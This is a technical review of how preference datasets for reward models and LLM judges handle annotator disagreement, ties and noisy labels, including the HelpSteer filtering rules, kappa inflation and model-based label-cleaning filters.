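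Neither addition catches annotators who have misunderstood the guidelines, because they will give the same wrong answer each time. Researchers can look for these mistakes by asking annotators to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They explained their labels and later checked the explanations, including their own. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepts it. On the same data, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) finds that the four annotators used the labels in different proportions and agreed only moderately.

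*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) covers social media posts in which annotators highlighted the words behind their choice between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58.2% of pairs of annotators who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently read the post but applied different thresholds for "hateful".

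None of this evidence on reasons comes from preference pairs, though *PADMÉ* (2026), a dataset for testing models that evaluate AI agents, comes closer. Three annotators compared 150 pairs and recorded how sure they were. On the 41 pairs where all three were certain, their agreement was 0.545, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the other 109, it was 0.270. Uncertainty explains part of the conflict, but the annotators still disagreed fairly often when all three were certain.

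### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, who say which response they prefer, if either, and whether the preference is significant or slight. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, including those its public release leaves out because of high disagreement. Three to five annotators score each response separately, and Zhang and colleagues treat a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

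A pair counts as diverging if annotators disagree about which response is better, unless all of them reported only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The definition excludes many near-ties, but it includes pairs where three annotators significantly prefer one response and one slightly prefers the other. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response has at least one annotator who significantly prefers it.

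These rates alone do not show that people want different things. Suppose every pair had a right verdict and each annotator independently missed it 12% of the time. Ignoring ties and strength of preference, four annotators would split on 40% of pairs. Three annotators with a 9% error rate would split on 25%. Evidence of real disagreement therefore has to come from the pairs themselves.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each column add up to more than 100%.

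| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

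Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, with factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influencing over 75% of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) restates this as less than 25% pure annotation error, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The last row of the table counts pairs where a response contains an error, which one annotator may have missed and another may have noticed but not minded. It does not count annotators' own errors, such as misreading the prompt or clicking at random, and neither does any other row. A careless vote on a long and a short response would probably be counted under length. The table does show that people had something to disagree about in most of these pairs.

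In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair, which makes conflicts harder to interpret. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between such groups on individual items. If both experts choose A and both crowdworkers choose B, the experts may have caught an error, or their tastes may just differ from the crowdworkers'.

### How reward models and judges treat diverging pairs

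Zhang and colleagues trained several scalar reward models on Llama 3 8B and found that they mostly did not mark diverging pairs by giving the two responses nearly equal scores. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average score gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for agreement than to the figure for a tie.

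They also tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs with significant disagreement. Every standard reward model, including those trained on each annotator's vote separately, scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5.

Even if a model did shrink the gap between two scores, the smaller gap could reflect either real disagreement or a near-tie. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of votes can express a split only by moving the two scores closer together.

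Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompted judge that could declare ties. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, about as often as in pairs with an agreed winner (73.1%) and far more often than in agreed ties (42.6%). The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2, where it picked a winner in 57.3% of diverging pairs, 64.6% of pairs with an agreed winner and 51.9% of agreed ties. When annotators split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

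### What the published noise rates count

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate noise rates for five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labeled it | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
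| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source program for finding mislabeled data, and divided the number of flagged samples by the total. Cleanlab compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that was not trained on that label, and flags labels that strongly conflict with the predictions. Pan and colleagues describe no human check of the flagged samples and no use of split votes. The rates therefore measure how often labels conflict with a classifier's predictions, which mistakes and disagreements can both make more frequent, but they are not counts of either.

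A low rate is only weak evidence that the labels are right. If annotators consistently favor longer responses, the classifier can learn to do the same and will flag few labels. A low rate also doesn't mean that annotators agreed. HelpSteer's 3.58% is compatible with the 24% divergence in its successor, HelpSteer2, because the two figures measure different things. UltraFeedback's 6.09% cannot be human disagreement, because GPT-4 assigned the scores.

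A high rate may also be weak evidence of mistakes. Pan and colleagues' samples are single responses, so the classifier has no alternative to compare. HH-RLHF has about 161,000 training pairs, half the number of samples in the table, which suggests that they split each pair into a chosen and a rejected response. The chosen response in one pair can easily be worse than the rejected response in another, so these labels would be hard to predict even if every comparison were right. A classifier guessing at random would contradict about half of the labels, which is close to SHP's 47.77%.

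Cao and colleagues cite a broader estimate that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent". That phrase covers both mistakes and disagreement, so the figure is not an estimate of the share of wrong labels.

### The argument for filtering

The usual argument for dropping contested pairs has four premises:

1. Each pair has a true verdict.
2. The labels on contested pairs often miss it.
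3. Something observable, such as a split vote, reveals the miss.
4. Removing the pairs costs little.

Cao and colleagues explicitly adopt the first premise, assuming that every pair has a noise-free preference and that the observed label may be a corrupted version of it. How well the premises hold depends on the kind of pair.

| | True verdict? | Does the label miss it? | Can a filter detect the miss? | Is removal cheap? |
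|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes | Yes, unless other votes correct it | Often not, if annotators share the mistake | Only if few right labels go too |
| Near-tie | Barely | There is little to miss | It can detect closeness | Yes |
| Real disagreement | No | There is nothing to miss | It can detect a split | Often not |

An agreement filter, which drops pairs on which annotators split, is a poor way to catch mistakes. A careless vote shows up as a split, but the other annotators have usually outvoted it. If each of three annotators independently errs 9% of the time, the majority is wrong on only 9% of the split pairs, so dropping them all discards about ten right labels for every wrong one. On harder pairs, where each annotator errs 40% of the time, the majority is wrong on 40% of the split pairs. Even then, most of these labels are right, so dropping them weakens the total training signal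 toward right verdicts. The filter also keeps any label that all three annotators got wrong.

The argument's first two premises don't hold for near-ties. A simpler reason to drop these pairs is that their labels are close to coin flips, so over many pairs their effects on the judge mostly cancel and training loses little without them.

When the disagreement is real, the first premise fails and the next two fail with it, because a split vote then shows only that the annotators split. Judging by the causes that Zhang and colleagues list, an agreement filter would also remove many pairs that differ in length, format or willingness to comply, so the judge would get less training on those differences. Some evidence suggests that filters remove disputed pairs and not just difficult ones. When model judges filtered the pairs in *PADMÉ*, they tended to remove those on which annotators had split,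 but annotators had not been significantly less confident about those pairs. The removed groups were small, at 36 and 10 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

### Whether filtering erases minority views

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* warns that treating all disagreement as error can flatten differences in values that preference data might otherwise preserve. The danger is easy to see in RE-PO, which trains assistants on weighted labels and does not drop any. Its weight for a label is

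$$
w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}
$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the labeled response is better according to the model in training, and $\eta$ is the annotator's estimated reliability. The method repeatedly updates $\eta$ towards the average weight of that annotator's labels.

Suppose an annotator consistently prefers short responses and most others prefer long ones. The model gives a probability of 0.2 to half of her labels and 0.8 to the rest. If her reliability starts at 0.9, the average weight of her labels is 0.83. Using that as her new reliability lowers the average to 0.75, and with the model held fixed, the estimate eventually falls to 0.5, the same as for someone who flips a coin, even though she has been consistent. Her unpopular labels then get a weight of 0.2, and the opposite verdicts get 0.8.

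Cao and colleagues estimated a reliability for each of 227 MultiPref annotators. Most were near 1, but some were much lower. Weighting the labels by these estimates raised a Llama 3 8B assistant's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 36.7% to 41.1%. A language model judges that benchmark, so the gain does not show whether the low-reliability annotators were careless or merely had unusual preferences.

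Defenders of filtering can reply that a judge rewarded for binary verdicts cannot express a minority view anyway. Suppose 70% of people prefer the short answer about necklaces, and one person labels each pair of this kind. A judge that always picks the short answer matches 70% of the labels, while one that picks each answer as often as people prefer it matches only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). Always siding with the majority therefore earns more reward. Keeping these pairs trains the judge against the minority, who might be better off if the developer dropped the pairs.

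The reply is right that the reward favors always choosing the majority's answer, but training usually stops short of that. With the drift penalty and the same illustrative values as before, the judge settles at 86% for the majority's choice if 30% of labels dissent, and at 94% if a filter has removed the dissenting labels. The minority's labels therefore affect how verdicts split across rollouts. Dropping only the pairs where a model disagrees with the label would remove that effect if the model shares the majority's taste. Dropping every pair with a split vote at least doesn't favor either side.

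Which view is in the minority can also depend on the prompt. People who like short answers may be outvoted on gift advice but win when the user is in a hurry. A judge can learn that difference from binary labels if the contested pairs stay in. If they are removed, the judge relies on the preferences it already has, and the lean towards compliance that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that these can be strong.

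The objection is therefore stronger against the binary reward than against filtering itself, and a reward that reflects how the human labels split would address it more directly. Among filters, the objection is strongest against those that drop a pair because a model disagrees with the human label.

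## Dropping ties, narrow margins and pairs on which annotators split

The simplest filters use only the human votes. Nvidia has published its rules for two datasets. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the response pairs in HelpSteer2 and described how they turned the votes into labels. Wang and colleagues then used nearly the same rules for HelpSteer3-Preference.

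### From votes to a label

1. As described earlier, three to five annotators rate each pair from -3 to 3, with positive votes favoring the second response. The scale has no zero, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look for small differences instead of sitting on the fence. Annotators can also answer that neither response is valid, if both are too bad for a winner to mean anything.
2. HelpSteer2-Preference ignores votes of "neither is valid". HelpSteer3-Preference removes the whole pair if even one annotator votes that way.
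3. A program keeps the three votes that agree most with each other.
4. If the highest and lowest of those three differ by more than 2, the pair is excluded.
5. Otherwise the rounded average of the three becomes the label. Pairs that round to 0 stay out of training, although HelpSteer3-Preference still includes them in its public release.

Three sets of votes show how this works.

| Votes | Three that agree most | Spread | Average | Result |
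|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, -2, -3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1 | 1.67 | Kept, with a preference of 2 |
| -1, -1, 1 | -1, -1, 1 | 2 | -0.33 | Rounds to 0 and stays out of training |
| 3, 3, -1 | 3, 3, -1 | 4 | 1.67 | Fails the spread test |

The first pair gets a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five annotators preferred the first response and the average of all five votes is 0. The other two pairs drop out despite two-to-one majorities. The third pair has two votes at the top of the scale and only a slight dissent.

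Because the scale has no zero, a pair enters training only if the three retained votes all favor the same response. Three votes for the same response never differ by more than 2, and their average never rounds to 0. Votes split between the two responses pass the spread test only if each is 1 or -1, and their average then rounds to 0.

With three annotators, this means that the vote has to be unanimous. With four, three have to agree. With five, at least three always agree, so a pair with five usable votes cannot fail the spread test. (Votes such as 3, 1, 1 and -1 are a special case. The mixed trio is as close together as the agreeing one, so the result depends on which the program picks.)

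The filter is therefore strictest on pairs with the fewest votes. *HelpSteer2* began with three annotators per response and added two more if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2. The average was 3.41 annotators, which suggests that about a fifth of the samples got the extra two. If the same people also compared the responses directly, the most contested pairs were the most likely to have five votes, and so to pass the spread test.

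The limit of 2 comes from HelpSteer2, which applied it to helpfulness scores from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 chose the limit to balance the amount of data against the noise, and acknowledged that annotators may differ because of taste as well as misunderstanding. On the helpfulness scale, the limit allows one annotator to give a response a 2 and another to give it a 4, but on the comparison scale it rules out almost any disagreement about which response is better.

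### How many pairs each rule removes

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the spread test removed about 1,000 pairs (10%) and left 9,125. Of those, 2,007 (22%) were ties, meaning their preference scores rounded to 0. Removing the ties left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 for training and 352 for validation. Together the two rules removed about 30% of the pairs.

Most of the ties probably have a two-to-one majority, and some of those majorities are right. If 60% are, then by the net-push formula the 2,007 pairs would move a judge about as far as 400 correctly labeled ones. Dropping them would be a small loss compared with the 7,118 pairs that remain.

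Dropping ties from HelpSteer3-Preference removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs than of the general, science and code pairs. Ratings for multilingual prompts cluster around 0, while ratings for the other three kinds cluster around -2 and 2. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations. A different company supplied the multilingual annotators, and the company that supplied the other annotators may have trained them to give firmer judgments. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less.

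Whether a pair counts as a tie also depends on whether annotators score each response separately or compare the two directly. When two responses in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, annotators comparing them directly still preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A dataset that builds its preference labels from separate scores, as RM-R1's does for HelpSteer2, has no label for these pairs.

### What kappa measures, and why filtering raises it

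Both papers report agreement between annotators as quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$
\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{random}}}
$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared gap between two annotators' votes on the same pair. $D_{\text{random}}$ is the average squared gap expected if each annotator chose each option as often as they really did, but without regard to the pair. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring makes large disagreements count far more. Votes of 2 and 3 contribute 1, while votes of -3 and 3 contribute 36. HelpSteer2 uses Cohen's kappa rather than measures for larger groups because few of its roughly 1,000 annotators rated the same samples.

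The final kappa is 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, and Wang and colleagues describe both as strong. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first excludes ties and the second appears to include them. With ties included, the HelpSteer2-Preference kappa is 0.843.

Neither figure is strong evidence of how well the annotators agreed, because the filter selects votes and pairs for agreement before anyone calculates kappa. Suppose three annotators choose among the six options at random. Before filtering, their kappa is 0. All three favor the same response on a quarter of the pairs, and only those pairs pass both rules. Within each surviving pair, the votes are random draws from 1, 2 and 3, or from their negatives, so $D_{\text{same}}$ is 4/3. Across the surviving pairs, the votes still run from -3 to 3, so $D_{\text{random}}$ is 28/3. Kappa after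 filtering is therefore 1 - 1/7, or about 0.86.

| Stage | HelpSteer2-Preference | Three annotators voting at random |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 | 0 |
| Closest three votes, spread of 2 or less | 0.843 | 0.83 |
| Same, without ties | 0.878 | 0.86 |

Random voting almost reproduces the published figures. If the software counts the move from -1 to 1 as a single step, the last figure for random voting is 0.77, which is still close to what many researchers would call strong. But the real annotators' kappa before filtering was 0.489, and the two rules removed about 30% of their pairs, while they would remove 75% with three random voters, so the real annotators were not guessing. The raw kappa and the share of pairs removed are therefore useful for comparing datasets.

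Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They attribute the high kappa in HelpSteer3-Preference to strict recruitment and quality control, but also to removing outlying votes and high-disagreement pairs.

Kappa for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores rose similarly, from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Some of the first increase may be a real improvement, because the researchers clarified their guidelines for difficult cases. But over the same period they began keeping only the three closest scores, and the annotation company removed people who consistently disagreed with others. The second increase came from the spread test. In total, the researchers excluded about half of the annotations.

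Kappa also depends on how spread out the votes are. It is 0.857 for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference and at least 0.894 for the other parts. Multilingual votes lie closer to 0, so $D_{\text{random}}$ is smaller and the same disagreement lowers kappa more. Calculated from the published figures, $D_{\text{same}}$ is roughly 0.9 for both multilingual and general prompts, so the multilingual annotators seem to have agreed about as closely as the others.

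### Ties that stay in

Rounding to 0 filters out pairs on which annotators have slight but opposite preferences, but it does not catch every tie. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators who consider two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. If all three annotators see a tie and follow this instruction, the pair enters training with a unanimous slight preference for the shorter response.

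These labels share a cause, so they do not cancel out. With enough of them, a judge would learn to choose the shorter of two equally good responses. That habit may be harmless, or even useful if annotators otherwise favor length, but it comes from the guidelines and is not evidence of what people want.

### What happens to preference strength

For scalar reward models, the treatment of ties also affects how strong a preference the model learns. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, apply a version of the Bradley-Terry model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a comparison can end in a tie. Let $\Delta$ be the first response's true score minus the second's. Then

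$$
P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{second wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\theta e^{\Delta}}
$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The parameter $\theta$ is at least 1 and determines how readily people call a tie. At $\theta = 1$ there are no ties and the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At $\theta = 2$, two equally good responses have a one-in-three chance of a tie, and each has a one-in-three chance of winning.

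Now suppose that annotators cannot declare a tie, and that those who see one choose at random. Each response then gets half of the tie probability. Liu and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes learns the difference

$$
\hat{\Delta} = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}
$$

The added term always has the opposite sign to $\Delta$, so the model learns a weaker preference than people have. The error is at most 0.22 for $\theta = 2$ and 0.96 for $\theta = 5$.

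Liu and colleagues analyze only forced choices, but the same equations show the effect of dropping ties. Among the remaining votes, the odds in favor of the first response are $(1+\theta e^{\Delta})/(1+\theta e^{-\Delta})$. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model learns the logarithm of these odds, which is larger than $\Delta$ whenever the first response is better and $\theta$ is above 1, so dropping ties exaggerates preferences. The table gives the result for a true difference of 1.

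| $\theta$ | Votes that are ties | Learned difference, ties forced | Learned difference, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 27% | 0.90 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 58% | 0.58 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.36 | 1.80 |

Neither method changes which response scores higher, so the distortion should matter less for a judge. Take 1,000 similar pairs at $\theta = 2$, with one vote each. About 576 votes favor the better response, 155 favor the worse one and 269 are ties. If annotators break the ties at random, those votes roughly cancel, and the better response leads by about 421 votes whether the ties are kept or dropped. Dropping them cuts training by about a quarter and has almost no effect on the judge. But the votes would not cancel if annotators broke ties by following HelpSteer3's instruction to prefer the shorter response.

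The experimental evidence for modeling ties is weaker than the mathematical argument. Liu and colleagues corrected for the forced-choice error while training small assistants with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a 160-million-parameter model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset from 53.3% to 60.4%, but 53.3% is barely better than guessing. At 2.8 billion parameters, the corrected model beat the uncorrected one in 55.8% of comparisons that had a winner with one language model as judge, and in 53.7% with another.

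Because they lacked human-labeled ties, they also asked two language models to find ties among the more than 160,000 HH-RLHF pairs. Llama 3 70B found 847 and Qwen2 72B found 3,553, about four times as many. The method that models ties beat the standard one more often as the share of these ties in the training data grew. But because the two counts differ so much, it is unclear how closely the models' ties match the ones people would report.

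### Reward models on equally good responses

Many prompts have several equally good answers. If a user asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, the women's singles champion is as good an answer as either of the men's doubles champions. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, tests reward models on prompts with one or more correct responses and at least three incorrect ones. Its score has two parts:

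- Accuracy, with a weight of 60%, requires every correct response to score above every incorrect one.
- Margin, with a weight of 40%, requires the gap between the worst correct response and the best incorrect one to exceed the gap between the best and worst correct ones.

A model can get full marks while clearly preferring one correct answer to another, as long as the gap to the incorrect answers is larger. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, therefore measured how often a model treats equally good responses as equal, meaning that their scores differ by no more than 10% of the spread in scores across all responses to that prompt.

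| Reward model | Ranks correct above incorrect | Treats equal responses as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

All four models separate correct responses from incorrect ones well, but they also treat equal responses as different more than half the time. The second column may make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because Viswanathan and colleagues also count all incorrect responses to a prompt as equal, and some wrong answers are surely worse than others.

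High ranking accuracy does not prevent this. Suppose a correct answer is worth one point more than an incorrect one, and the model adds random noise of less than half a point in either direction. Every correct answer still scores above every incorrect one, but two correct answers almost never get the same score.

The result for ArmoRM matters for judges because many of RM-R1's training labels came from ArmoRM's scores. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of five responses produces a label even if all five are equally good. A tolerance relative to the spread would not remove such pairs, because the highest and lowest scores always differ by the full spread.

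Viswanathan and colleagues also tested whether small preferences between equal responses are harmful. They trained scalar reward models on pairs in which only one response followed the instructions, mixed with pairs of equally correct responses in which the more hedged one ("possibly", "maybe") was always preferred. They then trained an assistant against these reward models. When the added pairs made up 20% of the data, the assistant eventually hedged excessively and followed instructions less well. At 10%, its performance also declined, but with less obvious hedging.

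This is a good argument for dropping ties whose labels follow a consistent taste. It does not apply to ties with random labels. The experiment also trained an assistant against a scalar model, so the effect on a judge could differ.

The proposed remedy keeps the training data unchanged and scores each response several times with small random changes to the reward model. It then groups responses whose scores are probably indistinguishable and gives every response in a group the same reward. For ArmoRM, this raised the share of equal responses treated as equal from 35.4% to 56.0%, but lowered the share of correct responses ranked above incorrect ones from 93.3% to 85.4%. The latter share fell by only about 2 points for each of the two Skywork models.

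The tests cover only scalar models. Where a scalar model would give two responses equal scores, a judge would split its verdicts evenly across rollouts. Training on a tied pair discourages an even split, because the fixed label rewards the same verdict every time.

### Thresholds above zero

Both HelpSteer datasets keep pairs with only a slight preference, so three votes of 1 are enough to keep a pair. A developer could instead require an average that rounds to at least 2. In HelpSteer2-Preference, slight preferences make up 33.3% of the 9,125 pairs that passed the spread test, so this stricter rule would leave about 4,090 pairs instead of 7,118.

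Slight preferences may be unreliable. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators use them only when the difference is minor or depends on personal preference, or when the responses are tied. Slight preferences also seem more sensitive to the order of the responses. Annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference favored the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a gap of 5.1 points. Slight preferences account for 3.7 of those points, although they are fewer than half of all preferences. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the gap is not necessarily an error.

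The case for a higher threshold is weaker for judges. When annotators find one response clearly better, the judge probably does too, and a pair on which all the rollouts agree gives GRPO no learning signal. A threshold of 2 would keep many of these easy pairs and remove many of the close ones on which the judge's verdicts still vary, so it could slow learning even though the labels would be cleaner.

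Weighting pairs by preference strength is a milder alternative to dropping them. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by the strength rating, so a pair rated 3 counts three times as much as a pair rated 1, roughly as if it appeared three times in the data. This raised a scalar model's RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a larger score gap for stronger preferences gave no improvement from the same starting point. These results favor using preference strength in some form, but they don't test a threshold for dropping pairs, because slight preferences stayed in the data throughout.

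A developer without several human votes per pair could set a threshold on reward scores instead. Liu and colleagues give examples of HH-RLHF pairs with almost no average score difference across ten reward models. One pair is a convincing tie, since the user wants help with a running routine and both responses ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. In another, a user asks about the themes of *Oliver Twist*, and one response lists several while the other drifts into remarks about having children and lacking resources. The average score gap is also about 0, but most readers would probably prefer the list.

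The results from Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that dropping pairs whose scores differ by no more than 10% of the spread would remove only about 35% to 45% of the equal pairs, but at most 1% to 7% of the pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. These figures come from prompts with many responses. An ordinary preference pair has only two, which leaves no spread to compare the gap with, so the developer would need a fixed threshold, which depends heavily on the reward model. To judge whether two scores were equivalent, Viswanathan and colleagues used thresholds of 10 for the Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

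## Filtering by agreement among models

Many preference datasets record only one vote per pair, so a developer cannot find contested pairs by looking for split votes. The developer can use model scores as extra votes instead. If several reward models score the rejected response above the chosen one, the label may be wrong.

### Three ways to flag a label

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Eight of them use models to check labels and are variants of three basic filters. Each filter flags suspicious pairs, and a developer can drop those pairs or flip their labels.

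The reward-gap filter uses scalar reward models trained on the same dataset that it cleans.

1. Train eight reward models on the whole dataset, each with a different random seed.
2. For each pair, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen response's score, and average the result over the eight models.
3. Sort the pairs by this average and flag the lowest ones. Yeh and Li tried flagging 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

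This filter flags the same share of pairs however clean the dataset is. It can also miss wrong labels that the reward models have memorized, because those models were trained on the same labels the filter checks. Cleanlab, described earlier, avoids this by checking each label with a classifier that was not trained on it.

The committee vote uses ready-made reward models instead.

1. Choose six strong public scalar models. Yeh and Li took theirs from the RewardBench leaderboard.
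2. Count a vote against the label from each model that scores the rejected response higher, by however little.
3. Flag the pair if at least four of the six vote against the label. A stricter version requires all six.

The LLM check needs only one model. GPT-4o reads the prompt and both responses, in random order, and scores each response. The filter flags the pair if the rejected response gets the higher score.

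Yeh and Li read 100 HH-RLHF pairs on which the committee and GPT-4o disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually of similar quality. Some pairs had two harmful responses. Yeh and Li argue that GPT-4o has to pick one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the committee splits and is more likely to remove them. But if six models vote at random, at least four vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o. It would remove more only if its members tended to reject the same labels.

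### The 2024 origin

The reward-gap filter goes back to Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Fudan University. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the training data. For about 25% of the pairs, the average reward gap was negative, even though the models had trained on those labels.

In one such pair, the user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair is -5.86, compared with 0.0027 for the earlier tied pair about a running routine.

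Wang and colleagues then sorted a validation set by average gap, divided it into groups of 500 pairs and had GPT-4 label them. GPT-4's labels matched 16.4% of the human labels in the lowest group, 54.4% where the gap was near zero and 95.6% in the highest group.

Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The two lowest tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and the next two produced models that did about as well as guessing. The rest produced considerably better models. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths turned them into useful training data. But GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so these results may partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

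Later work took a similar approach. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorts HH-RLHF pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust ones, and reports that a reward model trained only on the robust pairs led to a better assistant. Yeh and Li credit the committee vote to *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024).

### Filtering by the size of the gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, use a filter that looks similar but removes different pairs. Their metric, preference difference or PD, is

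$$
\text{PD} = |R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)|
$$

where $R$ is a single scalar reward model trained on the full dataset. The filter keeps the pairs with the largest PD.

Because PD is an absolute value, a gap of -5.86 gives a PD of 5.86, and the filter would keep the study-advice pair with its wrong label. It would remove the pair about the running routine. PD therefore finds near-ties, much like the margin thresholds in the previous section, and ignores whether the model agrees with the label. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each, GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels in the fifth of pairs with the largest PD, but the filter would also keep the remaining 17%.

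Lin and colleagues justify PD with a derivation. If 60% of people prefer one response, an ideal loss would give the two possible labels weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but a dataset with one vote gives all the weight to one label. They express the average squared difference between the ideal loss and the one-vote loss as a product of two factors. The first shrinks as preferences become more one-sided, and the second, the average squared gap between the scores, grows with PD. When two responses have equal scores, the two losses are identical. The derivation therefore does not show that pairs with a large PD are better, so the support for the filter comes from the experiments.

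Those experiments used HH-RLHF to train reward models and then assistants. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the assistant's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Assistant | All pairs | Best random subset | Best PD subset | Share of pairs in best PD subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

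The gains are large, although Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size after seeing the results. It is less clear that a judge would benefit. The filtered Llama 2 reward models were about as accurate on held-out pairs as the unfiltered one. Filtering mainly made them more confident, as the equations for dropping ties predict. Wider score gaps may help when an assistant trains against a scalar model, but a judge outputs only a verdict.

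### Keep, drop or flip

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and 2,000 of the labels are wrong. A filter flags 2,500 pairs, of which 1,200 have wrong labels.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels | Right minus wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 8,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20% |
| Drop | 6,700 | 800 | 5,900 | 10.7% |
| Flip | 7,900 | 2,100 | 5,800 | 21% |

Dropping the flagged pairs almost halves the error rate but slightly reduces the total push toward right verdicts. Flipping them instead makes both figures worse. The filter catches 60% of the wrong labels and flags only 16% of the right ones, which is not especially bad. But the dataset has four times as many right labels as wrong ones, so most of the flagged labels are still right.

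Let $q$ be the share of flagged pairs with wrong labels. By the net-push formula, dropping these pairs raises the total only if $q$ is above one half. In that case, flipping their labels raises it more, so dropping never gives the highest total.

Dropping flagged pairs is useful because it raises the average push per pair whenever those pairs have a higher error rate than the rest. In the example, the average rises from 0.60 to 0.79. Flipping the flagged labels gives a higher average than dropping the pairs only if those labels are wrong more often than the remaining labels are right, which here would mean more than 89% of the time.

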